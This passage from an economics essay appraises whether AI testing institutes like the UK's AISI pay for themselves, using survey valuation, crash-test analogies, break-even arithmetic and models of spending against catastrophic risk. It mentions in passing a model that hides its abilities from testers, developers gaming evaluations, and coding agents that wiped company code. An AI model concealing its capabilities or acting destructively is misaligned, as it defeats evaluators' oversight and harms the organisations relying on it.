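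### Asking people what they would pay

EMBL-EBI could survey its users, but most people who benefit from AI testing never use a test. Economists can ask the public instead. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a programme and how people would pay for it, such as through a tax, and ask whether the respondent would pay a certain sum.

Florio and Giffoni (2020), in *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, surveyed a representative sample of French taxpayers about their willingness to pay for CERN. A slim majority said they would accept paying more tax for it. On average, respondents were willing to pay more than French citizens already pay towards CERN through their taxes. Willingness to pay varied with income, age and education, and especially with prior knowledge of science and interest in it.

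An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose 52 people out of 100 would pay €10 a year and the other 48 would pay nothing. Average willingness to pay is €5.20, so an annual tax of €4 per person passes a cost-benefit test even though 48 people would rather not pay it.

Many surveys ask each person about a single price, because a yes-or-no question resembles a vote. The economist then works out the average from the share who agree at each price. Suppose 70% of one group would pay £5 a year for a testing facility, 40% of a second group would pay £10 and 10% of a third would pay £20. This suggests that 10% of people value the facility at £20 or more, another 30% at between £10 and £20, and another 30% at between £5 and £10. Taking the lowest value in each range gives

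$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5 = 6.50$$

so average willingness to pay is at least £6.50, if people have answered truthfully.

People often overstate in surveys what they would pay, because they don't have to hand over the money. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Even a small overstatement per household adds up when a facility benefits a whole country. Britain has about 28 million households, so if each overstates its willingness to pay by £1 a year, the estimate rises by £28 million, nearly half of AISI's planned yearly budget.

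In 1993 a panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended safeguards to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, including personal interviews with a representative sample and questions in the form of a referendum. Surveyors can also remind people that they have other uses for the money, tell them that the survey may influence a real decision, or ask how sure they are and count only the confident answers. If half of the people who said yes at each price in the example weren't sure, counting only the rest would cut the £6.50 to £3.25.

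The survey behind the €3.2 billion figure for the LHC met some of these standards. In *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research*, Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016) describe it as the first estimate of what the general public would pay for discoveries in basic research. Interviewers questioned 1,027 students in Italy, France, Spain and Britain, who first read a one-page summary of what the LHC does. The students spent about 25 minutes on the questions, one of which took the form of a referendum. But students aren't representative of taxpayers, and although 73% said they would pay up to €2 a year, that is weak evidence of what their countries' graduates would pay for 30 years.

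Another common problem is that people give much the same answer whatever the size of the benefit. Suppose surveyors tell half of their sample that a testing facility would prevent 10 serious incidents a year and tell the other half that it would prevent 100. If both halves offer £5 per household, the facility is worth £140 million a year in either case, and each prevented incident is worth £14 million or £1.4 million, depending on which half the appraiser uses. People who answer like this are probably expressing support for a good cause. Asking separate groups about benefits of different sizes can reveal the problem but doesn't solve it.

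Some people say they would pay nothing because they object to the question. In a survey about AI testing, many would probably say that the developers should pay, which is an opinion about fairness and reveals little about what testing is worth to them. If an appraiser counts these answers as true zeros, the average is too low, but dropping them may make it too high, because some of those people really don't value testing. The best approach is to ask people why they refused. *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects*, by Francesco Giffoni and colleagues in EPJ, examines why people oppose a new collider.

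Choice experiments avoid asking directly about the value of a programme. Respondents choose several times between options that differ in a few features, one of which is the price. The economist then works out how much weight people give to each feature. Suppose the choices of a large sample fit the formula

$$U = 0.6\,p - 0.02\,c$$

where $U$ is how attractive an option is, $p$ is 1 if the facility publishes its results and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the yearly cost to the household in pounds. Publication is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or £30 a year, because a facility that publishes its results and costs £30 more is exactly as attractive as one that keeps them secret. In the usual model, about 55% of people would choose the facility that publishes if it cost only £20 more.

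*Open Access in Scientific Information* used a choice experiment as part of a cost-benefit analysis of OpenAIRE, a shared service for open research. OpenAIRE's users particularly wanted research platforms to work together and results to be easier to access. This kind of detail would help an AI testing institute decide whether to spend extra money on publishing more or on testing more models.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a choice experiment to study which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow, and calls the method more reliable than other ways of asking people what they prefer. Choice experiments do make it harder for people to give the answer they think the surveyor wants, but the choices are imaginary, so people may pay less attention to the price than if they had to pay it.

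Nobody seems to have published a survey that measures willingness to pay for AI safety. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a choice experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI that differed in their aim, in whether public or private bodies would be in charge, and in whether the rules would be national or international. They generally preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, especially if they saw AI as risky and unpredictable. The proposals didn't include a price, so the answers can't show how much anyone would pay. The figure of $100,000 a person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* is based on the value US policymakers put on a life, not on a survey.

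### Crash tests for new cars

Researchers can check whether crash tests protect people, which they cannot do for the other facilities. Programmes such as Euro NCAP crash new cars under fixed conditions, measure the forces on dummies and publish a star rating for each model. Police and hospitals record injuries from real crashes, so researchers can compare these with the ratings.

Simply comparing injury rates would be misleading, because careful drivers may choose cars with high ratings. Collisions between a high-rated car and a low-rated car of similar weight give a better comparison, since both drivers go through the same crash. Suppose 1,000 such collisions seriously injure 200 drivers of low-rated cars and 150 drivers of high-rated cars. (All the crash-test figures here are invented.) Drivers of high-rated cars are then 25% less likely to be seriously injured, which is good evidence that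 the rating measures real protection.

It doesn't show how many injuries the programme prevented. Ratings can prevent injuries by leading buyers to choose safer cars or manufacturers to redesign unsafe ones. But manufacturers might have made the same changes anyway because of new laws or better materials.

One way to separate these causes is to compare the kind of crash that the programme tests with other crashes. Suppose that in the ten years after testing begins, serious injuries fall by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second. Better roads and faster ambulances should reduce both, so the programme accounts for at most the extra 20 percentage points. If the first group had 10,000 serious injuries a year before testing, that is at most 2,000 fewer injuries a year.

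The calculation must also include the cost of making the cars safer. If the new designs add £100 to the cost of each car and people buy two million cars a year, the added cost is £200 million a year, or £100,000 for each serious injury prevented. The annual total may be far more than the cost of the tests.

The estimate would still be too high if a new law affected only the first kind of crash. It could also be too low, because a stronger passenger cabin protects people in crashes that nobody tests. Manufacturers may also learn to do well in the test without making the car much safer, for instance by strengthening only the part that hits the barrier. This can show up in injury records, because the rating will then stop predicting who gets hurt.

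### What carries over to AI evaluation

Copying a rate of return from one of these facilities would give an estimate that depends heavily on which facility is chosen and doesn't reflect anything AISI does. If AISI's £60 million a year brought the same average return as the National Measurement System, its net benefit would be about £655 million a year. With the LHC's return, it would be £13 million.

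The crash-test method depends on records of harm. Road injuries are common, and hospitals record them whether or not the car has a safety rating. Serious harm from AI is rarer, victims may not know that AI was involved, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about it. With little data, evaluators can't easily check whether a model that resists attacks in the laboratory also resists them in use, or whether developers have learned to pass the test without making the model safer.

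AI also changes too fast for the kind of evidence that the measurement laboratories use. Nayak and colleagues support a budget for 2025 to 2030 with data on better measurement from 2015 to 2019 and on innovation from 2009 to 2015. Data that old is reasonable for laboratories whose methods change slowly, but in an appraisal of AISI, data of the same age would predate ChatGPT.

Much of the older facilities' value comes from their long lives. The LHC analysis covers 33 years of costs and counts higher pay over 40-year careers as a benefit. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a benefit of £1 million a year is worth £18.4 million if it lasts 30 years but only £1.9 million if it lasts two, as it might for a test whose questions leak. Inspect and trained staff should remain useful longer than any one set of questions, so an appraiser should estimate a separate lifetime for each part of an AI facility.

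The questions these studies asked are more useful than their results. The measurement laboratories' economists asked where users would go if the laboratories closed. An appraiser of AISI could ask whether developers would turn to CAISI or a private firm, and which faults those testers would miss. The LHC study's method for valuing training could help value the experience staff take to an AI company or a regulator, as long as the appraiser compares them with similar people who never worked at the institute.

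An AI institute could also create the comparison that crash researchers get from road accidents. Suppose it has enough staff to test 10 of the next 20 models in depth. If it chose them at random, differences between the two groups after release would be due to the testing or to chance. Serious incidents would be too rare to compare, but the institute could count how many ways outsiders found to bypass each model's safeguards in the first six months. It would have to test all the most dangerous models and exclude them from the random selection, so the result would apply only to the others. With 10 models in each group, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

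## How much harm must a facility prevent to pay for itself?

An appraiser usually knows what an AI testing facility costs but can't forecast how much harm it will prevent. Break-even analysis uses the cost to calculate how large the benefit must be to cover it. The appraiser then only has to judge whether a benefit of that size is believable. A café owner who can't predict her sales can still calculate that she needs 90 customers a day to pay the rent and wages. If only 60 people a day walk down the street, the café won't cover those costs.

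### Working back from the cost

For a facility that makes a damaging incident less likely, the calculation is

$$R = \frac{C}{p \times L}$$

Here $C$ is the facility's annual cost, including any harm that testing causes, $p$ is the yearly probability of the incident, and $L$ is the loss if it happens. The expected loss per year is $pL$. The required relative risk reduction, $R$, is the share of that expected loss the facility must prevent to cover its cost.

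AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an AI incident that costs £10 billion. The expected loss is £500 million a year, so

$$R = \frac{66}{0.05 \times 10{,}000} = 0.132$$

To break even, AISI would have to reduce the yearly chance of an incident by 13.2% in relative terms, from 5% to about 4.3%. The £10 billion in harm from one incident would cover AISI's budget for about 150 years. At a 5% yearly chance, seven or eight incidents would happen in that time on average, and AISI would break even by preventing one of them.

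The institute has to find many more than 13.2% of the dangerous failures, however, because some of its findings change nothing. Suppose half of them would have been made anyway by developers or other testers, and half of the rest are never acted on. Only a quarter of the failures it detects then become prevented incidents:

$$\frac{0.132}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.528$$

The institute must therefore detect about 53% of the failures that would otherwise lead to such an incident. The test in the earlier example, which caught 80% of flaws, is good enough if the institute can use it on every important model. If some developers refuse access, the models the institute does test must account for at least 66% of the risk.

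AISI's planned budget falls to £60 million a year from 2026/27, which lowers the required detection rate to 48%. If the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 raised the budget to £100 million a year, the required rate would be 80%.

The next table shows how the required risk reduction changes with the probability and the loss, for a budget of £66 million.

| Yearly chance of the incident | Loss of £1 billion | Loss of £10 billion | Loss of £100 billion |
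|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 660% | 66% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 132% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 33% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

A figure above 100% means that the facility couldn't cover its cost even by preventing every such incident. If only a quarter of detected failures become prevented incidents, the facility can't cover its cost when the figure is above 25%, which rules out four of the nine cases. The other five have an expected loss of more than £264 million a year. An appraiser who can't estimate the probability and the loss separately can therefore ask whether the two multiplied together are likely to exceed £264 million.

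The appraiser can also solve for the yearly chance of an incident. If the institute detects 80% of failures, it breaks even when the yearly chance of a £10 billion incident is at least 3.3%. This is useful when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they may agree that the chance is above or below 3.3% without agreeing on a figure.

### Two RAND studies

In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. The report explores "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger built its scenarios by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, as Jackson describes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires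 Endurance* (2026). The scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more.

Many small incidents can add up to the same expected loss as a large one. A hundred incidents a year that cost £5 million each would also cost £500 million a year. The required reduction is still 13.2%, or about 13 fewer incidents a year. An institute might be able to show that from records, but no records could show that it had prevented one £10 billion incident in 150 years.

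Prevention lowers the probability of an incident, while mitigation and response lower the loss it causes. A testing facility can help with both, since a hospital that learns about a weakness can prepare a backup system even if the developer never fixes it. If testing cut the probability by 8% and the loss by 6%, the expected loss would fall by 13.5%, just enough to cover AISI's cost.

Better preparation by other people makes it harder for the facility to break even. Jackson recommends limiting how fast AI agents can act, keeping systems that work without AI, and making it possible to shut down one AI system in a data centre without closing the whole building. If such measures halved the loss to £5 billion, AISI would have to reduce the remaining risk by 26.4%. Under the earlier assumptions, that would require detecting 106% of failures, which is impossible. An appraiser therefore has to decide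 which other protections to assume.

Jackson outlines four futures in which AI brings large benefits but the cost of incidents varies from small to overwhelming. In the middle two, benefits and costs almost cancel out. He shows that a country whose incident costs are 5% lower than a rival's could eventually overtake it, even if the rival got advanced AI first. If AI brings a country £100 billion of benefits and £97 billion of incident costs a year, cutting those costs by 5% saves £4.85 billion and raises the net gain from £3 billion to £7.85 billion.

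That looks dramatic only because the net gain was so small. The £4.85 billion would be worth just as much if AI's benefits were ten times larger. Break-even analysis depends on the total cost of incidents. In Jackson's most favourable future, that total might be £1 billion a year, and cutting it by 5% would save £50 million, less than AISI's budget.

RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national research programme could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026).

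Research needs a slightly different calculation from a testing service, because the spending comes first and the benefits arrive later. If $A$ is the sum of the discount factors for the years in which the research is useful, the required reduction is

$$R = \frac{C}{p \times L \times A}$$

Suppose a programme costs £1 billion now, and its results reduce the same £500 million expected annual loss for ten years, starting in the fourth year. At a discount rate of 3.5%, $A$ is about 7.5, and the programme must reduce the risk by 27% to pay for itself. If the results are useful for only five years, it must reduce the risk by 49%.

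Research can also make AI more useful, so the result depends on assumptions about AI's benefits. If the programme brought £50 million a year of such gains over the same ten years, the required risk reduction would fall from 27% to 17%. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* seeks "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. A programme with a larger share of such benefits relies less on the chance of a disaster to justify its cost.

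Sharing tests also saves developers money, and that benefit doesn't depend on an incident. If AISI saved them £26 million a year, preventing harm would only have to cover the other £40 million, and the required detection rate would fall from 53% to 32%. But the tests that developers would otherwise have run would have found some of the same faults. If that raises the share of AISI's findings that would have been found anyway from half to three-quarters, the required detection rate is 64%, which is higher than before counting the savings.

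### Evidence on the size of the loss

Records of AI incidents contain much more detail about what went wrong than about what it cost. Jackson lists coding agents that wiped companies' code, outages at Amazon after AI-assisted software changes, a leak of sensitive data to employees at Meta, and a chatbot that falsely accused a basketball player of vandalism. He draws on news stories and an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He gives no cost for any of these incidents, but concludes that costs up to mid-2026 were relatively modest and fell largely on the people and organisations that caused them.

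A public facility has the least reason to prevent companies from losing their own code, because they already have a strong incentive to be careful. Losses to other people are less likely to be recorded. Repair bills also leave out damage to a person's reputation or a child's wellbeing, and an appraiser would have to use a value per statistical life to include deaths.

Some missing losses don't belong in the calculation. Jackson counts unrest caused by job losses among the possible harms of AI, but testing a model for dangerous abilities would do little to prevent that unrest. Including such harms in $L$ would make the required reduction look smaller than it is.

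Averages from past incidents can also be badly misleading. Suppose 999 incidents cost £100,000 each and one costs £10 billion. The average is about £10.1 million. Someone who had collected only the 999 smaller incidents would estimate an average of £100,000, about a hundred times too low.

The absence of a huge loss so far is weak evidence of how likely one is. If a £10 billion incident had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of four years without one would be 81%, compared with 96% if the yearly chance were 1%. Four years without an incident are therefore nearly as likely in both cases, but to pay for itself the facility would have to cut the risk by 13.2% in the first and 66% in the second. Past years also become a poorer guide to future risk as people give AI systems more to do.

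The figure of £10 billion is realistic for a failure in widely used software. In 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, which people had to repair by hand. Jackson puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion (roughly £9.7 billion) worldwide. AI didn't cause this failure, so the case doesn't help to estimate how often AI will cause one of this size.

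An AI model that thousands of companies use could also fail for all of them at once. Recovery might be quicker if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it without anyone visiting each machine. It might also be slower, because an AI agent could alter records for weeks before anyone noticed, whereas a crash is obvious immediately. Comparisons with deliberate cyberattacks must also account for attackers looking for another way in when a developer closes one, so removing 13.2% of the flaws may prevent fewer than 13.2% of the attacks.

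The CrowdStrike figures also show how much the result depends on standing, or whose losses the appraisal counts. CAISI's budget is about $10 million. If American firms face a 5% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss, CAISI would have to reduce that risk by 4% to pay for itself. On the same assumptions about its findings as for AISI, it would have to detect 16% of failures. With the $100 million a year proposed in Congress, it would have to detect 160%, so it couldn't pay for itself by preventing this loss alone. If the appraisal counted the worldwide loss of $13 billion, the required detection rate would fall to 62%.

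Industrial accidents are a better guide to how failures happen than to what AI failures will cost. Jackson relies on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, whatever safety devices they have. Two small faults can combine in a way no designer foresaw, as when one starts a fire and the other silences the fire alarm. If the system's parts are closely linked and everything happens fast, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects the same of AI agents connected to power grids, supply chains and other complex systems.

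If he is right, testing models one at a time can prevent only part of the harm. Suppose 40% of the expected loss comes from interactions that no test of a single model would reveal. AISI would then have to detect 88% of the remaining failures to break even, instead of 53% of all failures. Tests of whole systems might catch some of the interactions, but they would cost more.

Insurance claims could eventually provide better data on costs. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people feared insurers would drop terrorism cover because they couldn't estimate the size of future losses, and he sees similar uncertainty about AI. But if insurers exclude AI losses from their policies, there will be no claims to study.

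### Does a low threshold prove anything?

The main objection to break-even analysis is that it shows how much harm a facility must prevent to pay for itself, but not whether the facility will prevent that much. Two institutes with the same budget and facing the same risk need the same 13.2% reduction, even if one has excellent staff and the other has incompetent staff.

There is little evidence on what works. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain. They asked 24 American experts about it in a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Such a study can identify the measures experts find most promising, but it doesn't measure how much any of them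 reduces the risk.

A large enough assumed loss also makes almost anything look worthwhile. In the table, a 5% chance of a £100 billion loss lowers the required reduction to 1.3%. Human extinction, which Jones considers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, would lower it to nearly zero. Checking many combinations of assumptions doesn't solve this problem. AISI could break even in five of the table's nine cases (56%), but adding a column for a £1 trillion loss would raise that to eight of twelve (67%) without any new evidence.

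Several programmes can also claim the same benefit. If eight of them each cost £66 million and each had to remove 13.2% of the same risk to break even, they would together have to remove 106% of it, so they couldn't all pay for themselves, even if each looked sensible alone. A programme that breaks even may still be a poor choice. If spending £66 million on hospitals' computer security would prevent £132 million of harm, AISI would have to reduce the risk it targets by 26.4% to do as well.

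Defenders of the method can reply that it focuses attention on the assumption that matters. It can also rule out a programme. If the required reduction is above 100% under every assumption anyone finds plausible, the programme can't pay for itself by preventing that harm.

In the AISI example, halving any one of the probability of the incident, the loss, the share of findings that are new, or the share of new findings that people act on would double the required detection rate to 106%. But these quantities aren't equally uncertain. Reasonable people might put the yearly chance of the incident anywhere from 1% to 20%, and an institute can do little to resolve the disagreement.

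AISI can learn more about the share of new findings that lead to action by asking developers what they changed and retesting the model to check. If the share were 80% instead of 50%, the required detection rate would fall from 53% to 33%. If it were 20%, the required rate would be 132%, which is impossible, and AISI would gain more from getting developers to act on its findings than from building better tests.

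## How should rare catastrophes enter the calculation?

The break-even figures so far count only money losses, such as the cost of repairing computers. An AI catastrophe might kill millions of people, and an appraisal that left out the deaths would miss most of the harm. Economists include deaths using the value per statistical life, the amount official appraisals assign to small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

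### The official value of preventing a death

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value per statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate how much people would pay by asking them, or by looking at choices they make, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay.

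The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. Britain uses a similar measure, the value of a prevented fatality, which is much lower. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) refers appraisers to a Department for Transport data book for the figure. Francis (2018), *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, a reader's letter to a transport magazine, put it at £2 million for each fatal accident prevented. It has probably risen since, but £2 million is close enough for the examples below. According to the UK government, the British value comes from a very small survey in the 1990s, so the gap between the two countries may reflect differences in method as much as differences in how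 much people value safety.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would stop giving money values to the health benefits of its air-pollution rules, saying that the estimates implied too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). It had been using about $11.7 million per life, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. Leaving the value of saving lives out of a benefit-cost ratio has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is why HM Treasury tells appraisers to include it.

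The discount rate also matters, because a catastrophe may be years away. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year instead of the usual 3.5%, so preventing a death in ten years counts for 86% as much as preventing one today. At 7%, a rate that US regulators have used, it would count for 51%.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these values to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, $100,000 is equivalent to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3% and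 lost nearly 4% of GDP as a result. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 figure is a questionable extrapolation, because official values come from choices about very small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. Jones's full model accounts for this by treating each further dollar given up as a greater loss than the last.

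In the model, a typical person divides income $y$ between consumption and spending on safety, $x$. The risk of extinction, $\delta(x)$, arises once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption now, $V$ is the value of the rest of life for someone who survives and $\beta$ discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into

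$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

Here $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, $\eta$ is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. With values he considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

A fuller answer needs an assumption about how well the spending works. Jones uses

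$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $\alpha$ determines how fast spending removes that share. In his main case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones chose these numbers as plausible and did not estimate them from data.

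In the main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The risk arises after 20 years | 10.2 |
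| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

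The best level of spending was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, so that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, zero would become the best level if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

These results are probably too high, because the main case fails the simple test that Jones starts from. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and removes 0.33 points, worth $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but counts ten years of spending as if it lasted one year. With the full cost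 included, the best spending in the main case is zero, and 15.8% is the best spending when the risk is 10% rather than 1%.

Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the original results but end with the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that spending comes to about $2,900 per American, so it would have to reduce the risk by 0.029 percentage points to pay for itself. At the effectiveness assumed in the main case, it would reduce the risk by only 0.011 points. It would pay for itself if it were three times as effective, or if the risk were 3%.

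### The share of the risk that testing removes

Even a corrected model would not give the value of an evaluation facility. The spending in Jones's model covers everything that might reduce the risk, including safety research and slower development. An appraiser also needs to know the share of the risk that testing removes, which the model can't provide.

Suppose everyone in Britain has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in the next ten years. With 69 million people, that is 690,000 expected deaths, and preventing them all would be worth £1.38 trillion at £2 million each. Ten years of AISI's planned budget would cost £600 million. The table leaves out discounting.

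| Share of the risk that AISI removes | Expected British deaths prevented | Value | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 | £13.8 billion | 23 |
| 0.1% | 690 | £1.38 billion | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 69 | £138 million | 0.23 |
| 0.001% | 7 | £13.8 million | 0.02 |

AISI breaks even if it removes about 0.043% of the risk, or 1 part in 2,300. If £600 million were as effective as spending in Jones's main case, it would remove about 0.0009% of the risk. But Jones assumed the same rate for every kind of mitigation, so this figure isn't evidence about AISI in particular.

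Any row of the table could be right. AISI could remove 1% of the risk or more if the main danger is a model whose abilities show up in a test and whose developer would hold it back after a bad result. It might remove almost none if the main danger is a model that hides its abilities or a developer that refuses access.

### A case that ignores future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they give no weight to people who might live in the future. People who worry about extinction often appeal to the enormous number of those future people. Shulman and Thornley think that if losing them would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters would never accept that.

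Their own calculation covers nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

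Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range at the time, the benefit is

$$0.00055 \times 330\text{ million} \times \$7\text{ million} \approx \$1.27\text{ trillion}$$

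Discounting this at 7% over ten years leaves $646 billion, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The ratio rises above 20 with a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and less cautious assumptions about the discount rate and the value of a life.

The weakest part is the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, among a large number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Nobody can check this claim, however modest it sounds, and if the true reduction were 0.06 points, the package would fail on their cautious assumptions.

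A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole when part of it isn't worth buying. Suppose half of the $400 billion brings benefits of $500 billion and the other half brings $146 billion. The total is still $646 billion, but the second half costs more than its benefits are worth. Some measures also make others less useful. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer biological research and better monitoring for new diseases would each halve a 1% risk. Whichever comes first removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second removes only 0.25.

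Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of itemised costs of about $320 billion. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. They don't estimate how much of the package's 0.1-point reduction in risk would come from the AI measures, so their benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 can't be applied to AI testing.

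### Would a smaller country pass the same test?

The package would cost far more than its benefits are worth in Britain, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States and a lower official value for each life. The same 0.1-point reduction would prevent about 38,000 expected British deaths, worth £76 billion. Discounted at 7%, the benefit is £39 billion against a cost of about £300 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.13. Using the British discount rate of 1.5% raises the ratio only to 0.22.

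Shulman and Thornley first reply that their assumptions were cautious throughout. They rounded the cost up, assumed that all of it comes at the start and all the benefit at the end, and left out smaller catastrophes that the same measures would prevent. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the British ratio at the 1.5% discount rate is about 1.1, so Britain could barely justify paying for the whole package alone, and only by relying on the least certain number in the calculation.

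They also reply that countries can share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a coalition, if free riding didn't break it up.

The objection has less force against a testing institute, which costs much less. Ten years of AISI would cost about 0.2% as much as the package, and AISI would have to remove 0.043% of the risk to break even, counting only British lives.

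### When the worst outcomes dominate

Expected loss can depend almost entirely on extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing £1 billion, a 1% chance of losing £10 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing £100 billion, and so on. Each adds £100 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as the list gets longer. Economists call this a fat tail. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the additions would be £100 million, £10 million, £1 million and so on, and the total would stay below £112 million.

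The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, that something similar can happen to the value of avoiding a catastrophe. When people have little data, they don't know how widely outcomes can vary, and that uncertainty makes the tail fatter. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer. Suppose satisfaction from consumption $c$ is $-1/c$, and $c$ is 1 today. Losing 90% of consumption lowers satisfaction by 9 units, losing 99% lowers it by 99, and losing 99.9% lowers it by 999. If each of these losses is a tenth as likely as the one before, each adds about the same expected harm. If the pattern continues for larger and larger losses, the total expected harm has no upper limit, and there is no upper limit on what people should pay to avoid the risk.

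Weitzman took the result as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how the economist treats the worst cases, not as a reason for society to spend everything it has.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, when the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If both were true, the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against any tiny chance of ruin, such as an asteroid strike, and people don't behave as if they believed that. He also pointed out that society can learn about a danger and act before the worst happens. AI testing is one way to learn in time, so if it works, it makes the worst outcomes less likely.

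Using a value per statistical life avoids the infinity by capping the loss. If all 340 million Americans died, the loss at $10 million each would be $3,400 trillion, and a 1% chance of that would be an expected loss of $34 trillion, a little more than a year's US GDP. But the cap depends on whose lives the appraiser chooses to count. Including ten future people for every person alive, at the same value, would raise it elevenfold.

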